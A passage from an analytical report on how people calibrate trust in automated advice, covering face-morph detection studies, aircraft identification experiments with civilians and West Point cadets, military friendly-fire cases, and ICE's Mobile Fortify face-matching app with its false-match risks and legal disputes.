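The EINSTEIN Consortium's *Man vs Machine* (2026), a summary from a publicly funded research project, gives an average accuracy of 64.7% for border guards and 72.6% for face comparison experts when they also had a trusted live image. The figures come from *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022), which tested 469 people, mostly government employees who check identities, and 103 students.

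The researchers photographed 48 people and blended the photographs of similar-looking pairs in equal parts to make morphs, which they retouched to remove visible flaws. Participants compared each suspect photograph with a trusted image, such as one from an automatic border gate, and decided whether the suspect photograph was genuine or a morph. In a second test they saw only the suspect photograph. Accuracy is the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing gives 50%.

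| Group | With a trusted image | Photograph alone |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 56.9% | Not tested |
| Border guards | 64.7% | 55.2% |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% | 62.6% |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% | 61.5% |
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% | 64.6% |

The figures for border guards are uncertain. Only 30 took the first test and 26 the second. The paper also gives the same two results, to two decimal places, for participants in the category "other", which suggests a copying error.

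Seniority helped less than the EINSTEIN Consortium's summary implies. In the original results, the most senior document examiners (the third line) were only five percentage points ahead of the most junior (the first line). The summary's figure of about eight points is the second line's lead over the first. Length of training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference.

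Practice during the test seems to have helped more. Average accuracy rose from 57.5% in the first 100 comparisons to 69.5% in the last 100, a gain described as small in the summary. Participants saw their score after each block, so feedback may have contributed. But the same 48 people appeared repeatedly, and familiar faces are much easier to match, so the gain might not extend to strangers.

Godage and colleagues also tested two algorithms that compare the photograph with a trusted image. One was right about 98% of the time. The other labelled every photograph a morph and so scored 50%. On a test with equal numbers of morphs and genuine photographs, a border guard with 64.7% accuracy would be right in about 4% of disagreements with the better algorithm, assuming independent errors, and in about 65% of disagreements with the other. The same level of self-confidence could therefore be far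 too high with one system and reasonable with another.

Even the better algorithm wrongly flagged about 4% of genuine photographs. At a border, that would mean roughly 400 false alarms for every 10,000 genuine travellers, which someone would still have to sort through.

### Combining people with an algorithm

One way to divide the work is to consult a person only when the algorithm is unsure. Ibsen, Nichols and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Conditional Face Image Manipulation Detection*, using answers from 787 people, only 4% of whom analysed faces professionally. The photographs included morphs, retouched faces and face swaps. The table gives the results of the test in which a quarter of the photographs were manipulated. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published measures.

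| Who decided | Accuracy | Manipulated photographs caught | Genuine photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 65.3% | 85% | 41% |
| Algorithm alone | 75.0% | 73% | 24% |
| Algorithm, with people consulted on about a fifth of cases | 79.8% | 71% | 17% |
| Both on every case, combined by machine learning | 84.8% | 68% | 10% |

Combining people with the algorithm raised accuracy because fewer genuine photographs were wrongly flagged, but the combination caught slightly fewer manipulated ones than the algorithm did alone. The result in the third row is due to the choice of cases, since the researchers consulted people only when the algorithm leaned weakly towards "manipulated". People could therefore clear a false alarm but could not catch a manipulation that the algorithm had missed. Accuracy is also a generous measure here, because calling every photograph genuine would have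 scored 75%.

Groups can also judge better than individuals when their answers are pooled. Rathgeb, Nichols and colleagues (2022), in *Crowd-powered Face Manipulation Detection*, combined the answers of up to seven people and got the best results when they gave more weight to confident answers. Confidence was therefore some indication of who was right, even though the individuals were only moderately accurate.

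### Professionals who receive bad advice

None of these tests involved professionals deciding whether to accept an AI's answer. *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, a doctoral thesis by Ng (2024), compared 28 professionals with 28 novices of similar age and the same balance of men and women. Most of the professionals were facial examiners, so they were closer to the specialists described above than to ordinary passport officers.

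Each person judged 40 pairs of faces and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then saw the AI's answer, rated their trust in it and gave a final answer. Ng told them that the AI's reliability was unknown. The AI was wrong on half of the pairs, which is no better than guessing.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals' accuracy | 95.4% | 71.8% |
| Novices' accuracy | 87.5% | 68.2% |
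| Professionals' trust in the advice (out of 100) | 55 | 35 |
| Novices' trust in the advice (out of 100) | 72 | 52 |

The professionals were significantly more accurate than the novices when the AI was right, but not when it was wrong. Right advice probably raised accuracy, so wrong advice caused only part of the fall of 24 percentage points between the two conditions. Both groups trusted wrong answers less than right ones, so they had some ability to spot bad advice, but they still followed some of it.

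People who were less confident in their first answer were more likely to change it, as in the chess experiment. But their confidence did not predict how much they trusted the AI's advice, and Ng could not confirm that people decided by comparing their self-confidence with their trust in the AI.

The novices were generally more confident than the professionals, although they were less accurate. Ng suggests that professionals had learned their limits from feedback during training. The two groups may also have used the rating scale differently.

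### Why the job teaches so little

Officers at a passport desk rarely get that sort of feedback. White and colleagues suggest that this is why experience did not make the Sydney officers more accurate. People recognise friends and relatives so easily that they may underestimate how hard it is to match strangers, and without feedback an officer has little reason to correct that mistake.

The feedback officers do get is misleading. When an officer stops a genuine traveller, a longer check usually clears up the mistake, and the officer may hear about it. But an impostor who is admitted has every reason to keep quiet. Officers therefore know almost only about the impostors whom somebody caught, so an officer who misses one in seven can appear to have a perfect record.

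Agencies do not have the missing information either. According to *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy*, the true number of impostors at the British border is unknown, partly because of poor records of arrivals. Some cases are discovered only by chance. The Conversation's *Passport staff miss one in seven fake ID checks* mentions that two of the 227 passengers on MH370, the Malaysian airliner that disappeared in 2014, were travelling under false identities.

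Officers would learn slowly even from complete feedback, because impostors are so rare. Suppose an officer checks 400 travellers per shift and one in 125,000 is an impostor, the rate implied by the wider American count in the first section. The officer would meet an impostor about once in 310 shifts. An officer who missed 14% of impostors would make one mistake in about 2,200 shifts, or roughly ten years of work. Even if the true rate were ten times as high, an officer would have only about one mistake a year to learn from.

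Agencies could provide more practice by adding test cases with known answers. White and colleagues suggested in 2015 that passport offices insert known matches into the lists that staff check, mainly to measure how often staff miss them. The same cases could show staff their own mistakes. But training with feedback has produced only modest gains in face matching, and both Australian studies recommend choosing staff by testing how well they match faces.

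## Aircraft identification by the public and by West Point cadets

The largest experiment on trust in a system and self-confidence in a security task used aircraft instead of faces. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether military aircraft were friendly or hostile, and gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst. In a later study using the same task, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, followed wrong advice less than half as often as young civilians.

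Identifying an aircraft resembles a border check in some ways. In both tasks, a person compares an image with a reference in a few seconds, chooses between two answers and may receive wrong advice. Either wrong answer also does harm, since a gunner may shoot down a friendly aircraft or let an enemy through.

The aircraft task is simpler than checking faces at a border. Participants could identify each aircraft from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail, but no such list of features exists for faces. Border officers can also refer a traveller they are unsure about for a longer check, whereas participants had to choose, and nothing happened if they were wrong.

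### Ten aircraft and an unreliable adviser

The survey took place in 2022 in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, with about 1,000 people in each country. The samples represented all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only people in cities.

Respondents first identified five practice aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then identified ten more, five easier and five harder, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After their first answer they received a recommendation and could change their minds, except in about one round in nine, when they received no advice and had to keep their answer.

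The adviser was either an AI or a human analyst. Horowitz and Kahn told respondents either that it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or that it was still in testing, and randomly chose whether its advice was right or wrong.

The advice was therefore right only about half the time, even when the researchers described the adviser as well tested. Respondents probably could not discover this, because the researchers describe feedback only for the practice rounds. Anyone who believed the description had good reason to follow the adviser.

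### Trust in AI, confidence in the system and self-confidence

Horowitz and Kahn argue that three attitudes affect whether people accept advice. The first is trust in AI generally, which they measured with seven statements such as "I think artificial intelligence is dangerous." The second is confidence in the particular system, which they tried to raise or lower by describing how much it had been tested. The third is self-confidence, which they measured with the practice score.

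The distinction between trust and confidence draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Trust in this sense comes from knowing someone or sharing experience with them, while confidence comes from norms and institutions, such as the people who test an algorithm. Both are beliefs about whether the advice will be right, but a person can have one without the other. For example, someone who is wary of AI may still accept a system that has passed many tests.

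This account resembles relative trust, except that it divides trust in the adviser into two parts. But a questionnaire, a description and a practice score have no common scale, so the experiment cannot show whether a given respondent trusted the adviser more than themselves.

### How often people switched

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the roughly 80,000 decisions in which they received advice. The advice must have agreed with their first answer about half the time. If they switched only when the advice contradicted them, they switched in about 46% of those cases, compared with 35% in the student-support experiment.

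People switched their answers only 1.7 percentage points more often when the AI was described as well tested, and 1.6 points more often when the human analyst was. The description had little effect on people whose trust in AI was below the median and a larger effect on those above it. People who distrust AI in general may therefore disregard evidence about a particular system. In harder rounds, people switched about 3.5 points more often after AI advice.

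Horowitz and Kahn predicted that people who knew almost nothing about AI would avoid its advice, people who knew a little would rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot would fall in between. They drew on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge of a subject overestimate how much they know.

To test the prediction, they gave each person a score from 0 to 1 that combined results from a two-question quiz on AI, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI applications. The table gives the estimated probability of switching after AI advice, with other factors held constant.

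| Measure | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The rise and fall match the prediction, but the fall is less certain than it appears in the table. The published equation for the combined measure gives 16% only at a score of 1. The highest score in the summary statistics is 0.86, where the equation gives about 19%, nearly the same as at the bottom of the scale. The equation also peaks at about 0.42, although three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31. The raw averages peak nearer the middle of the sample.

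Other research has found a simpler pattern. *Professor Gil Appel Finds Lower AI Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (GW TAI, 2025), from a George Washington University programme on trustworthy AI, reports that people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it. The researchers, Tully, Longoni and Appel, attribute this to a sense that AI is magical. They found that the relation depends on whether a task seems to need distinctly human qualities. If comparing wing shapes does not seem to need them, the two results may not conflict.

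None of these influences was large. A model that included difficulty, practice score, the description of the adviser, age, sex, education and country explained about 1.5% of the variation in switching after AI advice.

### Practice scores as a measure of self-confidence

People who scored higher in practice switched their answers slightly less often. With each additional correct practice answer, switching after AI advice fell by about 1.1 percentage points. People with no correct answers switched in over 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 18% for people with five. After advice from the well-tested human analyst, however, people switched about 24% of the time regardless of their practice score.

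Horowitz and Kahn conclude that self-confidence makes people less likely to take advice, as Chong and colleagues found with chess puzzles. But Horowitz and Kahn inferred self-confidence from the practice score rather than asking people how confident they felt. Someone with two right answers may have felt more confident than someone with four.

Chance probably accounted for more than four-fifths of the variation in scores between people. The variance was 1.46, only a little more than the 1.25 expected if everyone had been equally good at the task. The average score was 2.65 out of five, and guessing would have given 2.5.

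This makes the score a poor measure of skill, but it may make the result more informative about confidence, because a lucky score can raise people's confidence without improving their skill. If respondents took their scores seriously, confidence may partly explain the fall in switching. Asking them to rate their confidence after the practice rounds would have helped to test this.

### Switching and over-reliance

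The other weakness is that Horowitz and Kahn write about automation bias, but their main measure counts every change of answer, even though switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, uses a stricter standard, under which people must tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The fall from 25% to 16% could mean that knowledgeable people rejected more wrong advice, more right advice or both.

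The appendix comes closer to answering this, with an analysis of switches that either corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Among people with low practice scores, corrections rose from about 50% of these switches for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. People who guessed and switched indiscriminately would have been at about 50%, so those with the most background seem to have had some ability to recognise good advice. Few people had that much background, though, so the 70% figure is uncertain.

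### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, counted right and wrong advice separately. In May 2025 they gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets and compared the results with those of 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds with AI advice, because some of the harder images hid a feature needed for the right answer.

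| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Over-reliance, as reported | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Over-reliance when the advice was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Under-reliance, as reported | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The two estimates of over-reliance differ because they use different totals. The reported rates are shares of 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, which are close to the numbers of easier rounds in which people would have received any AI advice, right or wrong. Over-reliance was possible only when the advice was wrong, in about half of those rounds, so the rate among rounds with wrong advice is about twice as high as the reported rate.

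The cadets' advantage may be larger than either estimate suggests. Wrong advice can make people give up a right answer only if their first answer was right, and cadets' first answers were probably right more often. If first answers were as accurate as during practice, members of the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the advice was wrong (18.2 / 52), and cadets about 11% (8.3 / 77). First answers were probably somewhat less accurate in the main rounds, because those had a time limit.

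The figures for under-reliance are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted everyone who got correct advice and did not switch answers as having rejected it. Given the totals, this probably includes people who were already right and sensibly kept their answer, so the 45% is likely to be far above the true rate of under-reliance.

That also weakens two of the paper's conclusions. One is that people were more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice, which the counting method alone could produce. The other is that cadets and civilians were equally averse to the AI. Cadets probably gave fewer wrong first answers, so they had fewer chances to reject a correction, and similar totals could come from different behaviour.

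### Training, selection and timing

Kahn and colleagues suggest that training made the cadets less likely to over-rely on AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. All West Point cadets learn about AI and its military uses, and the academy's theme for 2024–25 was "The Human and the Machine". On the knowledge questions, cadets scored 0.53 out of 1 and the public scored 0.27. Cadets were also more doubtful that AI is generally more accurate than people.

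Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described it as well tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. Elsewhere the paper reports overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, apparently counted differently. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of good calibration. Considering evidence about testing is sensible, but it could not make anyone more accurate here because both versions of the adviser were right only about half the time.

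The paper's model gives little support to the idea that knowledge of AI explains the difference between cadets and the public. When the model controlled for whether someone was a cadet, neither AI background nor trust in AI was significantly related to over-reliance. If lessons about AI protected people from over-reliance, those who knew more about AI should have over-relied less. However, the measure of AI background was crude, and other parts of military training might matter more.

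Self-selection is another possibility. West Point selects its students from people who choose a military career, so cadets may have been more careful than other young people before their first lesson. Their practice scores fit this explanation, because comparing three features with a guide requires attention but no knowledge of AI. The course director invited 529 cadets, and the 236 who completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit, may have been unusually conscientious.

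Some members of the public, by contrast, may have clicked through the survey without thinking. Someone who answered at random would give a right first answer half the time and then change it half the time, so they would appear to be misled by a quarter of all wrong advice. If a quarter of the public did this and the rest behaved like cadets, overall switching would be about 23%, as in the survey, and over-reliance on wrong advice would be about 12.5%. Careless answers could explain a good part of the gap between the cadets' 8.3% and the public's 18.2%, but probably not all of it.

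The cadet sample was also small, with only 20 recorded cases of over-reliance. The difference looks very secure in a simple comparison of rounds (p < 0.001), but that comparison doesn't account for each person contributing several rounds. In the model that does, cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times the public's (95% confidence interval about 0.19 to 0.81). Cadets probably did better, but the advantage could be modest or very large.

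The surveys were also three years apart, and chatbots became widely used in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because the aircraft task had not changed and the average person still knew little about AI. Yet they accept that the cadets' greater AI background came partly from exposure to new tools since 2022. If background affects reliance, as the 2023 paper argues, the gap between the surveys could matter. Nationality could matter too, because the comparison group came from nine countries with different attitudes to AI.

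In its headline, Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the result to training. Horowitz said more cautiously in the article that the result suggests such training could be effective, and that the cadets' training is probably not typical of today's armed forces. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to a course on AI, then give all of them the aircraft task. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would be easier but less conclusive.

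Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason in the 2023 survey to expect the public to differ from the military staff who would do this job. Whatever the cause, the cadets' results cast doubt on that assumption, since these future officers did much better in practice and followed wrong advice less often. The assumption may be safer for face matching, where ordinary passport officers do about as well as students.

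### Other evidence from armed forces

Officer cadets can also disregard advice that would help them. For *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers in Australia in 2024. Each watched 12 short videos of a person approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels, either right or wrong, like those produced by object-recognition software.

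The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' decisions. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Dobos and colleagues think the cadets relied on their own eyes, perhaps because the instructions warned that the labels could be wrong.

If so, their confidence was sometimes badly misplaced. In one set of videos, the person carried either a rifle or a camera. The published model implies that, with sharper footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when it was a rifle but only about 29% of the time when it was a camera. A correct label could have improved many of their decisions in the camera videos.

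Serving personnel have also shown reluctance to act on AI advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments with a replica of an AI system for choosing military targets. The experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, a co-author, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI. The difference was greatest when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

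This preference for human sources was a mistake only if the AI was at least as accurate as the officers. The experiment also did not reproduce the pressure of a real war.

Two air-defence systems illustrate how an organisation's training and rules can encourage over-trust or under-trust. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can identify and attack aircraft automatically, but the Army's guidance favoured the automatic mode, while the Navy gave more weight to human decisions.

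In 2003, Patriot missile units in Iraq misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died. The Army's training had relied on rote drills, and operators had learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, a human operator had confirmed the system's mistake. In 1988, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as a civilian aircraft that was climbing, but the crew reported it as a descending military aircraft and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

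It is unclear from these cases how much the rules contributed. The Vincennes crew was fighting Iranian ships at the time, and extreme stress may have mattered more than the Navy's preference for human judgement. The Patriot incidents involved faults in software and displays as well as training. It is still risky to assume that military training generally protects against over-reliance, because the Patriot operators were trained too.

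## Mobile Fortify, the face-matching app of US immigration agents

American immigration agents may be learning from their agencies how far to trust Mobile Fortify, a phone app that identifies people from their faces, much as the Patriot crews learned from the Army how far to trust a machine. According to a member of Congress, officials at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, called a match "definitive". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE and CBP, says that agents must confirm the results and make the decision themselves.

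### From a photograph to an immigration record

An agent points a phone at someone's face, and the app sends the image to CBP. CBP's systems compare the image with government records and return possible matches with biographical details, according to La Nación's *El nuevo método del ICE para identificar migrantes*. The app can also take fingerprints without contact and read identity documents.

404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* describes user manuals that list what the results can include: a person's name, date of birth, nationality, the number the government assigns to a non-citizen, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation. If the search finds no match, the agent sees no further information, according to a guide by the advocacy group Just Futures Law (2026).

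CBP built the app's underlying system for the border. 404 Media revealed the app in June 2025 in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, reporting that it relies on the system that photographs people as they enter and leave the country. DHS says the app was first used in May 2025, according to FedScoop. By January 2026, officials had counted more than 100,000 uses, according to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*.

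The Japanese company NEC supplies the matching software, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. Biometric Update's *ICE’s facial recognition app is new* notes that NEC's algorithms have consistently ranked among the most accurate in US government tests. But agents on a street have less control over light, angle and movement than officers at a desk, so those rankings are a poor guide to the app's error rate in the field. MeriTalk reports that DHS says ICE did not train, test or evaluate the AI models itself. CBP, which runs the models, may have done so.

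### Why a large gallery produces more false matches

At a passport desk, software can compare the traveller with the photograph in one document. This one-to-one comparison checks whether the traveller is who they claim to be. Mobile Fortify can instead search a gallery of stored images to identify a person. This search can produce a false match if the person resembles anyone in the gallery, not just the one person pictured in a document.

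According to the user manuals, the gallery contains 200 million images. The databases behind the app hold more than 1.2 billion, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f* in each comparison, and an agent scans someone who is not in the gallery of *N* images. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. The table gives that probability for two invented thresholds.

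| Images searched | Looser threshold (*f* = 1 in 10 million) | Stricter threshold (*f* = 1 in 10 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (a passport) | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
| 300 (passengers on a flight) | about 1 in 33,000 | about 1 in 33 million |
| 200 million | almost certain | 2% |
| 1.2 billion | almost certain | 11% |

The looser threshold would very rarely accept the wrong person in a passport check, but a search of 200 million images would produce about 20 false matches on average. The stricter one removes nearly all of them but misses more true matches. These figures are less exact for real galleries, which hold several photographs of some people, reducing the number of different faces, but also photographs of relatives who look alike.

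A good overall record can hide these errors. Suppose agents make 100,000 scans against a 200-million-image gallery at the stricter threshold, and 10,000 of the people scanned have no photograph in it. About 200 of those 10,000 will produce a false match. If the software correctly identifies 95% of the other 90,000, it returns 85,500 correct matches, so 99.8% of all its matches are correct. Yet every match for someone with no photograph in the gallery is wrong, and that group could easily include an American who has never applied for a passport.

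An agent who compares the two faces may still miss a wrong match. The search picks out the most similar faces among millions, so the agent has to tell a person from a close lookalike. Passport officers did badly at this task in the Australian test described earlier.

Even a correct match only identifies the person. The agent also needs accurate information about that person's immigration status, and Just Futures Law warns that the databases may contain inaccurate data. Someone who became a citizen after their record was last updated could be matched correctly and still appear to be a foreigner.

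### The dispute over what a match proves

The claim that ICE treats matches as final comes from Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. In a statement quoted by Common Dreams, Thompson said ICE officials had told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. According to Thompson, they also said that an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identifies the person as an alien.

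This account is second-hand, from a political opponent of the administration, and only the word "definitive" is presented as the officials' own wording. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), in an analysis published by ACLU of Maine, called the practice irresponsible but prefaced its criticism with "if true".

Thompson said an officer *may* ignore a birth certificate, which leaves the choice to the officer. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports the claim as saying the app *should* be trusted over a birth certificate, which sounds like an instruction.

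DHS's published position is very different. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), a protest by civil liberties groups, quotes the latest DHS policy they knew of, which bars the use of face recognition for identification as the "sole basis" for enforcement. DHS goes further in its description of the app, according to La Nación's *El ICE y las nuevas formas de rastrear migrantes*. It states that AI results are neither the sole nor the main basis for enforcement, and that agents must confirm them through established procedures and additional information. Agents may accept, reject or question the results.

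Both sides agree that agents use the app to establish immigration status as well as identity, but they disagree about what else an agent has to consider. If a match settles a person's status and the agent may disregard evidence against it, the match is at least the main basis for what the agent does next. Both accounts could be accurate if practice differs from written policy, or if it changed between Thompson's statement in 2025 and La Nación's articles in June 2026.

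DHS's own classification of the app adds to the doubt, because it lists the app as "high-impact", a federal category for AI that can serve as a principal basis for decisions affecting rights or safety. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that DHS removed a visa database from that category because its results were not a principal basis for any decision. DHS says much the same about Mobile Fortify's results but still lists the app as high-impact. It may be doing so out of caution, since the category depends on what a tool could be used for.

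### Encounters on the street

The clearest known error happened in Oregon in 2025, when officers scanned a detained woman's face during an immigration raid and the app returned two different names, both wrong. 404 Media obtained this account from a CBP official's testimony, which makes it stronger evidence than a complaint from an opponent of the app.

The app gave two different names for the same woman, so the officers could tell that at least one was wrong. A single scan would have given them one plausible name and no sign of an error. The gallery may have held no usable photograph of her, and small differences between the scans may have brought up different lookalikes.

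404 Media's *How a US Citizen Was Scanned With ICE's Facial Recognition Tech* describes a scan in Chicago that worked in the person's favour. Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old citizen, said immigration agents stopped him as he walked home from a gym. He told them he was a citizen but had no identification on him, and they put him in a car and handcuffed him. Then they photographed his face. He recalled an agent saying, "He does got papers", and they let him go.

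Here the match corrected the agents' mistaken suspicion. Agents who distrusted the app, or who were too sure of their own impression, might have held him for longer. His case fits the officials' claim, reported by The Independent, that the app has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. But the agents handcuffed him before they checked, and his release depended on the government having a usable photograph of him. If the search had found nothing, the agents would have known no more than before, but they might have taken the blank result as a sign that he was lying.

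Agents also scan people they have not arrested. 404 Media's *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples’ Faces on the Street* describes a video in which a Border Patrol agent stops a boy on a bicycle, who has no identification, and asks a colleague, "can you do facial?" The colleague scans the boy's face, looks at the phone and asks him to verify his name. Michigan Public (2025) describes what appears to be the same video, places it in Aurora, Illinois, and adds that the boy said he was 16 and a citizen. Asking for a name is a much more useful check if the boy gives it before the agent reads out the result than if he only has to confirm it.

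Like the Champlain crossing, these encounters cannot show how often such errors happen. A person whom agents scan and quickly release has little reason to contact a reporter.

ProPublica's *Search More Than 500 Cases of U.S. Citizens Detained by Immigration Agents* lists 519 citizens detained between January 2025 and 21 October 2026. Agents held more than a hundred citizens after questioning their citizenship, according to ProPublica's *More Than 500 U.S. Citizens Have Been Detained*. DHS denies arresting citizens by mistake. ProPublica does not attribute these detentions to the app, and some have other causes. In April 2025, a month before DHS says agents began using the app, a 20-year-old citizen spent more than 24 hours in a Florida jail despite having proof of citizenship.

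### When the organisation sets the level of trust

If ICE does instruct agents to treat a match as final, an agent who distrusts the app and feels sure that the person is a citizen must act exactly like an agent who trusts it completely. Neither trust nor self-confidence affects the outcome. Because the over-trust is built into the rule, an agent who follows it can over-rely on the app without personally over-trusting it.

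In that case, only a change in the rule would help much. Training could teach agents about lookalikes, and feedback could help them judge their own accuracy better, but they would have no authority to use what they had learned.

Such a rule would be reasonable only if no other evidence could make a match doubtful. A birth certificate can do so, as another invented example shows. Suppose that of 10,000 matches identifying someone as deportable, 9,900 are right and 100 are wrong. Suppose also that 1% of the correctly matched people can produce a convincing but false or borrowed birth certificate, and that half of the wrongly matched people can produce a real one. Then 149 people show a certificate, 99 of them matched correctly and 50 wrongly. A match is right 99% of the time overall but only about two-thirds of the time when the person shows a certificate.

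An agent who ignored the certificates would therefore be wrong about a third of the people who showed one. A birth certificate is not conclusive either, since it has no photograph and could belong to someone else, so there is good reason to check it, perhaps with fingerprints or a call to the office that issued it. People who have never had a passport are among those most likely to depend on a birth certificate. Their photographs may also be missing from the gallery, in which case any match is false.

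CBP's rule for failed face matches at airports also removes an officer's judgement, but it leads to a longer check. A rule that makes a match final would instead end the inquiry when more evidence is most useful. A mistake is also more harmful, because it can lead to detention or deportation rather than a wait.

If ICE permits but does not require agents to disregard a birth certificate, their self-confidence matters. A confident agent could examine the certificate and release the person. But official backing for the match would make release the riskier choice for the agent, and that risk could outweigh any doubts about the match.

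DHS's stated policy does not require agents to accept the app's match, but it depends on them confirming matches well. In the face-matching experiments, people were poor at judging which of an aid's answers to overrule. An agent who confirms a match by comparing the same two photographs may repeat the software's mistake. Fingerprints, documents and questions that only the right person could answer are better checks, because they are less likely to fail for the same reason.

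### A version for local police

ICE also planned an app for local police officers who do immigration work on its behalf. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could receive it. An ICE privacy document from September 2025 describes searches of more than 250 million records, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*.

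The officer would receive either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE, but not a full immigration record. This design takes most of the judgement about immigration status away from officers, who may know little about it. It partly addresses the criticism Nate Wessler of the ACLU made to Cox, that police would make immigration decisions without being trained to.

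The reference code also creates a second stage before an arrest, much like secondary inspection. When the officer contacts ICE staff, they can catch a false match if they look for new evidence, but if they only read out the record that the software selected, the officer will hear the same mistake from a second source and may become more confident in it.

### Courts, Congress and federal rules

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over its immigration operations. Their complaint, *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), lists a "Biometric Scanning Policy" among the policies they allege are unlawful. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet*, the plaintiffs argue that when DHS moved the technology from ports of entry to city streets, it abandoned earlier privacy limits, including citizens' right to opt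 out and prove their identity with documents.

The government asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Sara Ellis heard arguments on 2 September and scheduled a ruling for 17 November, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*. A ruling at this stage decides whether the case can go ahead, not whether the allegations are true.

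404 Media's *Congress Pushes DHS for Details on ICE’s New Facial Recognition App* reports that Thompson and two other Democrats asked DHS for the app's legal basis. The Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE’s Use of Mobile Fortify* describes the group's request for records on the app's use and safeguards, which it has taken to court. Records of how often and why agents overrule a match would be especially useful for judging whether they exercise the discretion DHS describes.

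Thompson has also proposed a bill to confine the app to ports of entry. DHS would have to destroy new images of citizens within 12 hours, according to a staff summary from House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. The bill would end street scans, including those that might clear someone like Gutiérrez.

Federal rules already require agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, train its users and offer a way to appeal. The White House budget office told agencies to stop using any such system that did not comply by 3 April 2026. In June, La Nación reported that DHS was still analysing the app's effects. That report may have reflected an old entry in DHS's public list of AI systems, which DHS did not update until July.

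A ruling in a Kentucky police case may influence how courts treat arrests based on a face match. In November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (quoted in ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). The case did not involve Mobile Fortify, and immigration arrests follow different rules from criminal ones.

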